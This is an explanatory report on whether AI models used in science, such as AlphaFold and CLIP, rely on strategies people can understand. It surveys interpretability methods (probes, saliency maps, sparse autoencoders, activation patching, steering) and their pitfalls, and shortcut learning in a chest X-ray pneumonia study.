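# Whether high-performing AI systems in science use strategies that people can understand

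## What would it mean for an AI system to use a strategy people can understand?

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer fits a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. Scientists use these networks to predict protein shapes, the weather, the properties of molecules and the outcomes of neuroscience experiments, and at many of these tasks the networks now match or beat human experts. The fitting process, rather than a programmer, produces the procedures they use to reach their answers. Researchers are increasingly trying to find out what these procedures are, whether they resemble a scientist's reasoning, and whether a person could follow them. The last two questions are separate, because people can understand a method that nobody would think of using, and they also rely on methods they cannot explain, such as how they recognise a face.

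The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests prediction methods on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. For most of the test proteins, the prediction was about as good as an experiment. Yet nobody can extract a rule for folding proteins from the program. AlphaFold places hydrogen bonds correctly, although its designers gave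 it no formula for scoring them.

### What programmers write and what training adds

Programmers do specify many features of a neural network. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between units, how each unit responds to its input, the measure of error and the method for reducing it. AlphaFold's designers also built in some geometry. The distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle, so the network updates its information about one pair of amino acids using the two other pairs that complete a triangle with it. Choices like these give a network an inductive bias, a tendency towards some kinds of solution when several would fit the data.

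They do not fix the solution, which depends on the parameters, the thousands to billions of numbers that the network uses to multiply and shift the signals passing through it. These start out more or less random. During training, the computer runs a batch of proteins with known structures through the network, measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It then repeats this with the next batch. AlphaFold went through about 10 million samples in roughly a week, followed by four more days of fine-tuning. Nothing in this process rewards a procedure for being one that a person could state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify "how models learn, but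 not what they learn".

The network turns its input into a series of representations before it produces an answer. In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, and gave numerals as his example. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman and 100101 in binary. The Arabic form makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the binary form does the opposite. Inside a network, a representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input at some stage of processing. AlphaFold keeps two large tables of these numbers. One is for the protein's sequence and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The designers chose the dimensions of the tables, and training determined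 most of what the numbers in them stand for.

Much of this report's subject concerns one family of networks, the transformers, which include nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces (words, or amino acids) and gives each piece a list of numbers, a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step scores how relevant every piece is to every other, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to each vector a mixture of information from the others in those proportions. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each vector on its own. Both steps add their results to what was already there, so that, in the notation of Barez and colleagues, the vectors after layer $\ell$ are

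$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has made its contribution. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) AlphaFold's main stage stacks 48 blocks of a related design.

Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all of this arithmetic, but they have no description of it in other terms. A model's strategy is the procedure by which it gets from input to answer, meaning which information it uses and how it combines that information. A list of parameters conveys this very poorly.

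### Readable, used, and followed

People who say that a network "knows" some piece of science may mean different things. One is that researchers can read a human concept out of the network's representations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple predictor they train to recover a quantity, such as the number of objects in a picture, from the network's internal numbers. If the probe works on new inputs, those numbers contain the information.

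A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the vectors for the parts of the image that contain the objects. But replacing those vectors with ones from a different image, a technique known as activation patching, did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

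I think that second result is compatible with *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), even though the paper argues that a model can use only properties that are extractable from its representations, and may not use all of those. The argument concerns information that is present in principle, which a given simple probe may miss. The middle-layer vectors may also carry some intermediate signal rather than the count itself.

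A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this method for language models. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), it found that the success of an ordinary probe does not necessarily show how much a property matters to the task. But if performance survives the deletion, the model may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

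Understanding a strategy could also mean being able to follow the whole procedure. The most complete successes so far explain only small parts of a network. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, Chris Olah and his collaborators traced how the first five layers detect curves. The group of units responsible has around 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works: simple edge filters combine into short lines, short lines combine into longer lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. The team then used this description to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement responded to test images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test of the explanation, which seems right. But the explanation covers only curve detection, and much more would be needed to explain how the network tells one breed of dog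 from another.

More of the same work may not explain the rest. An explanation can identify a real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural description in human terms. A model could therefore be shown to use a biologist's concept as one part of a procedure that no biologist could follow.

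### Marr's three levels

Marr distinguished three levels at which such a system can be explained, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules people expect a bill to obey (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels its price) are together the rules of addition. The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it applies to them. For example, it might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device.

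The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child adding on paper and a cash register may use the same algorithm though they have no hardware in common. A calculator that works in decimal and a computer that converts everything to binary get the same totals with different algorithms. Strategy here means the algorithm, which is the middle level. Two systems that give the same answers match at the top level, but they may use different strategies.

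Neural networks fit the scheme imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) still finds the middle level workable for trained models, and splits the work at that level into studying what representations mean and studying what algorithms do with them.

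Whether two networks share a strategy depends partly on how finely one describes them, so a claim that they do needs to specify the level of detail. Modular addition, for example, is arithmetic on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. Researchers who analyzed networks trained on this task disagreed about how the networks performed it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the disagreement largely to comparing models at different levels of abstraction, and reports that the circuits differ but all implement one abstract algorithm.

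It can also be hard to tell what strategy people use. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that rules and logic may correctly describe the problem people solve when they think, while the mechanisms that solve it are closer to artificial neural networks. If so, the textbook account of an expert's reasoning may describe only the problem being solved, which is Marr's top level, and a model that doesn't follow the textbook may still reason as the expert does.

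### Like us, and understandable to us

A strategy is human-like if it uses roughly the same information and steps as a human expert. It is human-interpretable if a person can state it, follow it and use it to predict what the model will do, whether or not people work that way. A strategy can have both properties, only one of them, or neither.

| | People can state and follow it | Nobody has stated it in full |
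|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Learning a general rule first and its exceptions later | No settled case; fluent use of grammar is a candidate |
| Not human-like | Judging an X-ray by a hospital's mark; naming an apple by the label stuck on it | AlphaFold as a whole, for now |

People tend to forget the bottom left cell, which holds strategies that people can understand but don't use themselves. A model that judges an X-ray by the mark of the hospital that took it is easy to understand but works quite differently from a radiologist. Kästner and Crook give another example, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Investigators found units inside the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name,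 which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Strategies in this cell need not be mistakes. The algorithm for modular addition is mathematically sound, though people don't use it to tell the time.

For the top left, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) directly compares people with small networks. Both learned, over the same number of trials, to sort items that mostly followed a rule but sometimes broke it, and the same test classified their strategies. The proportions using each strategy were very similar. When the items came in no special order, the networks passed 60% accuracy on rule-following items after a median of 48 trials, and on exceptions after 144. All 63 networks fell below chance on the exceptions at some stage, as expected if they were applying the rule too widely. This behavioural evidence does not show that people and networks follow the same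 internal steps, but they are much less likely to share a pattern of mistakes by coincidence than to reach the same score.

The top right cell is hard to fill because showing that a model takes an expert's steps normally requires knowing those steps. Grammar is a plausible candidate, since people speak fluently without being able to say how, and language models may do something similar. AlphaFold goes in the remaining cell provisionally, because the right-hand column depends on what people have managed to understand so far. CLIP's confusion about apples also belonged in that column until somebody looked at the units responsible.

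### Why equal accuracy does not settle it

A model can get every answer right without having found the right method. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers, typically 16 of them, in ascending order. The models saw the same data in the same sequence and differed only in their random initial parameters. All reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention step from each trained model, some still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero.

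The two groups had learned different algorithms. In the first, a single attention step spreads its weight over several candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network apparently choose among them. In the second, one attention step handles numbers that are close together and the other takes over as the gaps widen. Only the second algorithm worked on lists longer than those in training. Longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded, and the one-step models fail on crowded lists, even a short run of consecutive integers. Random lists of 16 are almost never that crowded, so the accuracy score did not reveal the weakness. When Gatmiry and colleagues had models find the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution generalised better, so the more elaborate algorithm is not always the better one.

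Here a wider choice of test inputs would have exposed the difference. Marr relied on the same principle in his work on vision, where algorithms that share a computational theory fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio relied largely on this kind of evidence to reject their first account of how the brain matches the images from two eyes, but they kept the theory of what the brain was computing. A model may also have more than one strategy, so looking for a single one can mislead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that the circuit responsible for one variant of a task often does not explain the same model's behaviour on another.

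Sometimes no amount of testing from outside can show how a system works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which signals only travel forward, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. The feedback network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how far the parts of a system work as a single whole, and the other scores zero. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay could never tell them apart, however many trials they ran. Recording from a single unit inside the network distinguishes them, at odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials.

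## How can researchers find out what strategy a model uses?

Researchers can study a model's answers, read the numbers inside it, or change those numbers and see what happens to the answers. Reading the numbers establishes more about the model's strategy than studying its answers alone, and changing them establishes even more. But each of these methods can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong.

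Several popular methods for explaining neural networks produce an explanation even when the network has random parameters and has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking a method by running the whole analysis on such a network. The check resembles a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found that activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

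### Comparing errors and changing inputs

The least intrusive method is to give a model and a group of people the same items and compare which ones they get wrong. Two good performers agree on most items simply because both are usually right, so the comparison needs a correction. If the model is right with probability $p_m$, a person with probability $p_h$, and their errors are unrelated, they will be right together or wrong together on a fraction

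$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_m p_h + (1-p_m)(1-p_h)$$

of the items. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Kappa is zero when two performers' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and one when their errors coincide. If both performers are right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.5.

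A high kappa means that the same items are hard for the model and for people, which is some evidence of a shared strategy. But some items are hard for any strategy, such as a badly blurred photograph or a question with a mistake in the answer key. A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the strategies differ, because tired or careless people make errthat match nobody else's. The agreement between one person and another is therefore a better standard of comparison than a perfect kappa.

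A researcher who already has a hypothesis can test it by changing the input. If a model classifies X-rays by the hospital's mark, pasting in another hospital's mark should change the classification, and altering the lungs should not. The researcher needs both results because a fragile model will react to any change. The crowded lists that distinguished the two kinds of sorting network were a test of this kind. A related method, the inductive bias probe, trains a model further on small new datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them.

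Experiments that alter a model's input can go wrong when the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, because the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Edits also tend to change more than researchers intend. For example, pasting a mark into an image may leave a visible border, and the model may react to the border. These experiments also test only hypotheses that researchers have already thought of.

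### Attribution

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, so they can draw attention to something nobody suspected. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output $f$ changes when one input value $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For a photograph, plotting these scores gives a saliency map, which is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the answer most.

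The effect of a small change to an input can be a poor guide to how much that input matters. For example, if the output equals $x$ up to a maximum of 1, and $x$ is currently 5, the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one, but the scores then depend on what counts as blank. A saliency map also shows where the model is sensitive, but not what it is responding to there. A bright patch on the map at the edge of a lung could mean the model is responding to fluid, or to a scanner artefact in the same place.

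In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed their saliency maps. Plain gradients gave clearly different maps, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much sharper images, gave maps that hardly changed, so they must have depended mostly on the photograph. Other researchers found that they could alter an image so that its map changed but the model's prediction did not. A saliency map that looks sensible to an expert is therefore weak evidence of the model's strategy, because any map that outlines the right object will look sensible, whatever produced it.

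### Linear probes

Probes work on the representation instead of the input. To read a quantity $y$ from a vector $h$, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + c.$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to minimise the error on examples where they know $y$. For a yes-or-no property, they turn the sum into a probability. They keep the probe this simple because a large network might compute $y$ itself from raw information, and researchers would then learn little about the model.

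John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a way to measure this danger in 2019. In their control task, they give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same throughout the data, then train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. A model would not have learned these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. Researchers can then judge a probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

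Researchers can also test a probe on a random network. *Dead Salmons* describes an experiment with 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT, a well-known language model, with entirely random parameters. A simple probe could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones at better than chance, because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, and words such as "dreadful" carry the sentiment on their own. The fair comparison for a probe is therefore its score on an untrained network with the same design, which is often well above chance.

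Even a probe that passes these checks may be reading information that the model does not use, as happened with the transformers that counted objects. If a network's last stage has two units, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $2a + 0b$, then an input that gives $(a, b) = (3, 7)$ produces an output of 6. A probe with a weight of 0 on $a$ and 1 on $b$ reads $b$ perfectly. But if a researcher patches $b$ from 7 to 1, the output remains 6, while patching $a$ from 3 to 5 changes the output to 10.

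| State of the units | Probe for $b$ gives | Output $2a + 0b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 3,\ b = 7$ | 7 | 6 |
| $b$ patched to 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $a$ patched to 5 | 7 | 10 |

Finding the strategy is usually harder in real networks, because the quantities are correlated. Suppose that $b$ equals $2a + 1$ on every natural input, as it does here. Then the output always equals both $2a$ and $b - 1$, and no amount of recording on natural inputs can show whether the network uses $a$ or $b$. To find out, the researcher has to force a combination that never occurs naturally, such as $a = 3$ with $b = 1$.

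### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the features that researchers choose to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to list a model's features without choosing them in advance. SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. If this is right, a representation $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions in which nearly all the weights are zero, and a single unit will usually respond to several unrelated features.

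An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It encodes $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

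$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right],$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most of the activations towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some later versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

The result may be a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through. Researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A second language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. In science, expert labels can replace the descriptions. For example, *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) matched features from a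 protein model to entries in a protein database.

A high score shows that a pattern in the representation matches a description, but as with a probe, the model may not use that pattern. A more basic problem is that a dictionary can do well on reconstruction and sparsity, which the loss rewards, without containing the model's real features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two true features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which almost never occur together. One autoencoder unit responds to both and reconstructs each as $(½, ½)$, while the other unit never fires. The total error is 1 when it could be 0, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it, so training can stall there. The paper also shows that, under a simplified version of the loss, some dictionaries reach zero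 error without recovering any true features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how common such failures are, using artificial data whose true features were known. Each vector had 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 features from a list of 3,200. When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for scientific uses, where the rare features may be the interesting ones.

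Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, but they can at least train an SAE twice from different random starting points and check whether the same features appear. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096, and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Very small dictionaries can be quite stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93.3% of features matched across runs with a dictionary of 15.

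### Testing autoencoders against randomness

Korznikov and colleagues then tested on real language models whether researchers could use the usual scores to distinguish a normally trained SAE from a deliberately restricted one. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One restricted version kept the feature directions fixed at random values throughout training. Another let the directions move, but only within a set distance of their random starting points. A third fixed the encoder instead, so chance determined which inputs activated each feature.

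The version with limited movement performed almost as well as the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90, and explained 79% of the variation against 85%. It equalled or beat the trained SAE on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The version with entirely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. But it matched the trained SAE, at 0.70, when researchers had to identify a concept from the single best feature, because in a dictionary of that size some random direction will line up with almost any concept.

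The directions in the limited version were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees and gain a new component up to 0.6 times its own length, which is plenty of room to learn something. The encoder also trained normally in both versions with restricted directions. The close match in the headline results therefore shows that the scores barely change under a restriction that ought to matter if they measured whether training found the right directions. It does not show that a trained dictionary is no better than noise. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

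*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) later applied the same check to AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each ten-metre patch of land in 64 numbers. Each of those numbers was typically related to 12 of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas 88% of the SAE's features were related to at most one. This is weak evidence that the SAE had untangled the concepts, because most of its features matched no group and an SAE with fixed random directions had equally selective features. The trained SAE did reconstruct the 64 numbers more accurately, leaving an eighth as much of their variation unexplained.

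A different experiment randomised the language model and trained the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several versions that had random parameters, and with a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise as it entered the model. They scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

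The scores of trained and random networks may overlap because the word "Tuesday" enters even a random network as the same vector every time, so a feature that fires on "Tuesday" is real and easy to describe. But that feature reflects the text rather than a learned strategy. Heap and colleagues found that the models do differ in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained models this spread increases from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models features stay tied to one word or a few. The overlap in scores is also weaker in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess-playing networks found clear differences between trained and random versions.

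According to a reply in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other specialists accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic scoring. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, likewise argue that scoring a one-sentence description mixes up the quality of the sentence with the quality of the feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the rest are noisier than people had assumed.

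Requiring features to reappear when the SAE is trained again may help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes this as an additional requirement because it found that features from an untrained GPT-2 also get high description scores but do not reappear. Some interpretable structure in trained models is real. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 concepts in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. Its method found none of them in two untrained models and 11 in a third.

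### Patching, ablation and steering

The object-counting experiment relied on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a method with three runs. The first run uses an ordinary input and stores all the internal values. The second uses an altered input that lacks the information of interest. In the third, the researcher copies one component's value from one of these runs into the other and lets the rest of the computation continue.

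The swap can go in either direction. Researchers test whether a component is necessary by putting its value from the altered run into the ordinary run and checking whether the right answer disappears. They test whether it is sufficient by putting its ordinary value into the altered run and checking whether the right answer returns. Ablation is a cruder test of necessity, in which the researcher sets a component to zero or to its average value. The choice of value matters because some components never output zero in normal use. Forcing such a component to zero may severely disrupt the model, and researchers learn little about its usual job from that disruption.

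When a patch changes the output in the predicted way, the patched component can affect the output. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another component may compensate for the change. Suppose a network holds two copies of $a$, both equal to 3, and doubles whichever is larger. Reducing either copy to 1 leaves the output at 6, and only reducing both brings it down to 2. Large models show this kind of compensation, sometimes called the hydra effect, when one part takes over from another that researchers have removed. Patching can also produce a false positive if it puts the network into a state that never arises naturally and activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

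Steering changes a representation along a direction instead of swapping in a value from another run. A common way to find the direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects representations of inputs that have some property, $P$, and of inputs that lack it, $N$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h.$$

The model then continues from $h + \alpha v$ instead of $h$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly $v$ is added. If the output moves towards the property, and moves further as $\alpha$ grows, the direction $v$ controls something relevant to that property.

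The steering direction may also include much that is irrelevant to the output. In the earlier network with output $2a + 0b$, $b$ always equals $2a + 1$ on natural inputs. If inputs with the property average $(5, 11)$ and the others $(3, 7)$, then $v = (2, 4)$. Adding $v$ to $(3, 7)$ raises the output from 6 to 10, so steering works perfectly. But the larger component of $v$ is along $b$ and has no effect, since adding $(0, 4)$ leaves the output at 6, while adding $(2, 0)$ alone raises it to 10. Steering can therefore succeed with a direction that misdescribes what the network uses. The fairly good editing scores of the SAEs with random directions also suggest this.

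### Fitting a formula to part of a model

Symbolic regression tries to replace part of a model with an equation. Researchers record what goes into the part and what comes out, over many examples, and a program searches through formulas made of variables, constants and operations such as addition, division and square roots. It looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(g) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g),$$

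where complexity is usually a count of the symbols. The number of possible formulas grows explosively with the number of variables, so the method suits parts with only a few inputs. Researchers sometimes design the network with a narrow channel in the middle for this reason.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to producing a strategy that a person can state, follow and use to make predictions. But the formula may be accurate only within the range of the recordings. If they cover only angles below a tenth of a radian, for example, a search that favours short formulas will choose $x$ over $\sin x$, because the two differ by less than 0.2%. Quantities that vary together are again a problem, since both $2a$ and $b - 1$ fit the example network's natural behaviour exactly. A researcher can guard against these errors by testing the formula on inputs well outside the original range, by patching,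 and by replacing the original part of the model with the formula to see whether the model still works.

### When several explanations fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two layers of three hidden units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's units and connections, that could compute the function on their own without error. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations of which logical operation each unit performed.

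They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for the task and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as one of the algorithms required. They found 159 such places in total, some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. None of the trained networks had just one circuit with just one interpretation.

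The problem also arises in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer should be Anna. They searched for one small subnetwork that could complete them correctly, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time, and removing either one from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, so by the usual standards each would count as the circuit for the task.

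Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs the task in many overlapping ways at once. The search may instead have partly created the subnetworks it found, because the program chose which of about 32,500 connections to keep by optimising performance on the task, which is itself a kind of training. The program also tested each subnetwork with the rest of the model switched off, so a subnetwork that can do the task alone may play a smaller part when the whole model is running.

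Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which researchers would normally take as a sign of different mechanisms. Yet connections found with one set of words generally worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Models also seem to use different mechanisms for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task worked on each other's inputs. Researchers can tell these two situations apart by testing each circuit on the other's inputs, but not by comparing connections alone.

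Circuits may not be specific to their tasks either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components recur reliably for a given task, but removing them harms performance on other tasks just as much. Circuits made of individual units are more specific, but they share few units from one example of a task to the next.

Several explanations may fit the same model, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities and predict the same motions. An engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes may need only one explanation that works. A claim that a model reasons as a biologist does is harder to support, because the biologist's procedure might be one of several that fit. Some questions about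 a model's strategy can still have definite answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. The same tests had found no such difference between rare and common words.

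## How can a shortcut be told from a signal that people had missed?

A model that uses information no expert would use may have found something that experts overlooked. Or it may have found a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the answer in the available data but has no connection with the phenomenon under study. Either can produce the same score on ordinary test data. Researchers often compare models that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small changes in its questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number.

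### Recognising the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

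Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, and 1.2% of those from another, the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore does well without using any information about the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those proportions, roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried the rule and got 0.861.

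When they scored the network on each hospital separately, it managed 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained on just one of the hospitals had scored 0.802 and 0.750 there. Pooling the data had barely changed how well the network found pneumonia within either hospital, so the rise to 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart. The score of 0.815 in Indiana is therefore less of a collapse than it looks. The network did about as well there as within its own hospitals, and lost only the advantage it gained when a test mixed them. (Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise.)

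A second experiment tested the explanation directly. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
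| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the hospitals were, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. Here the shortcut seems to have done harm, presumably because the network learned less about lungs when the hospital predicted the diagnosis so well.

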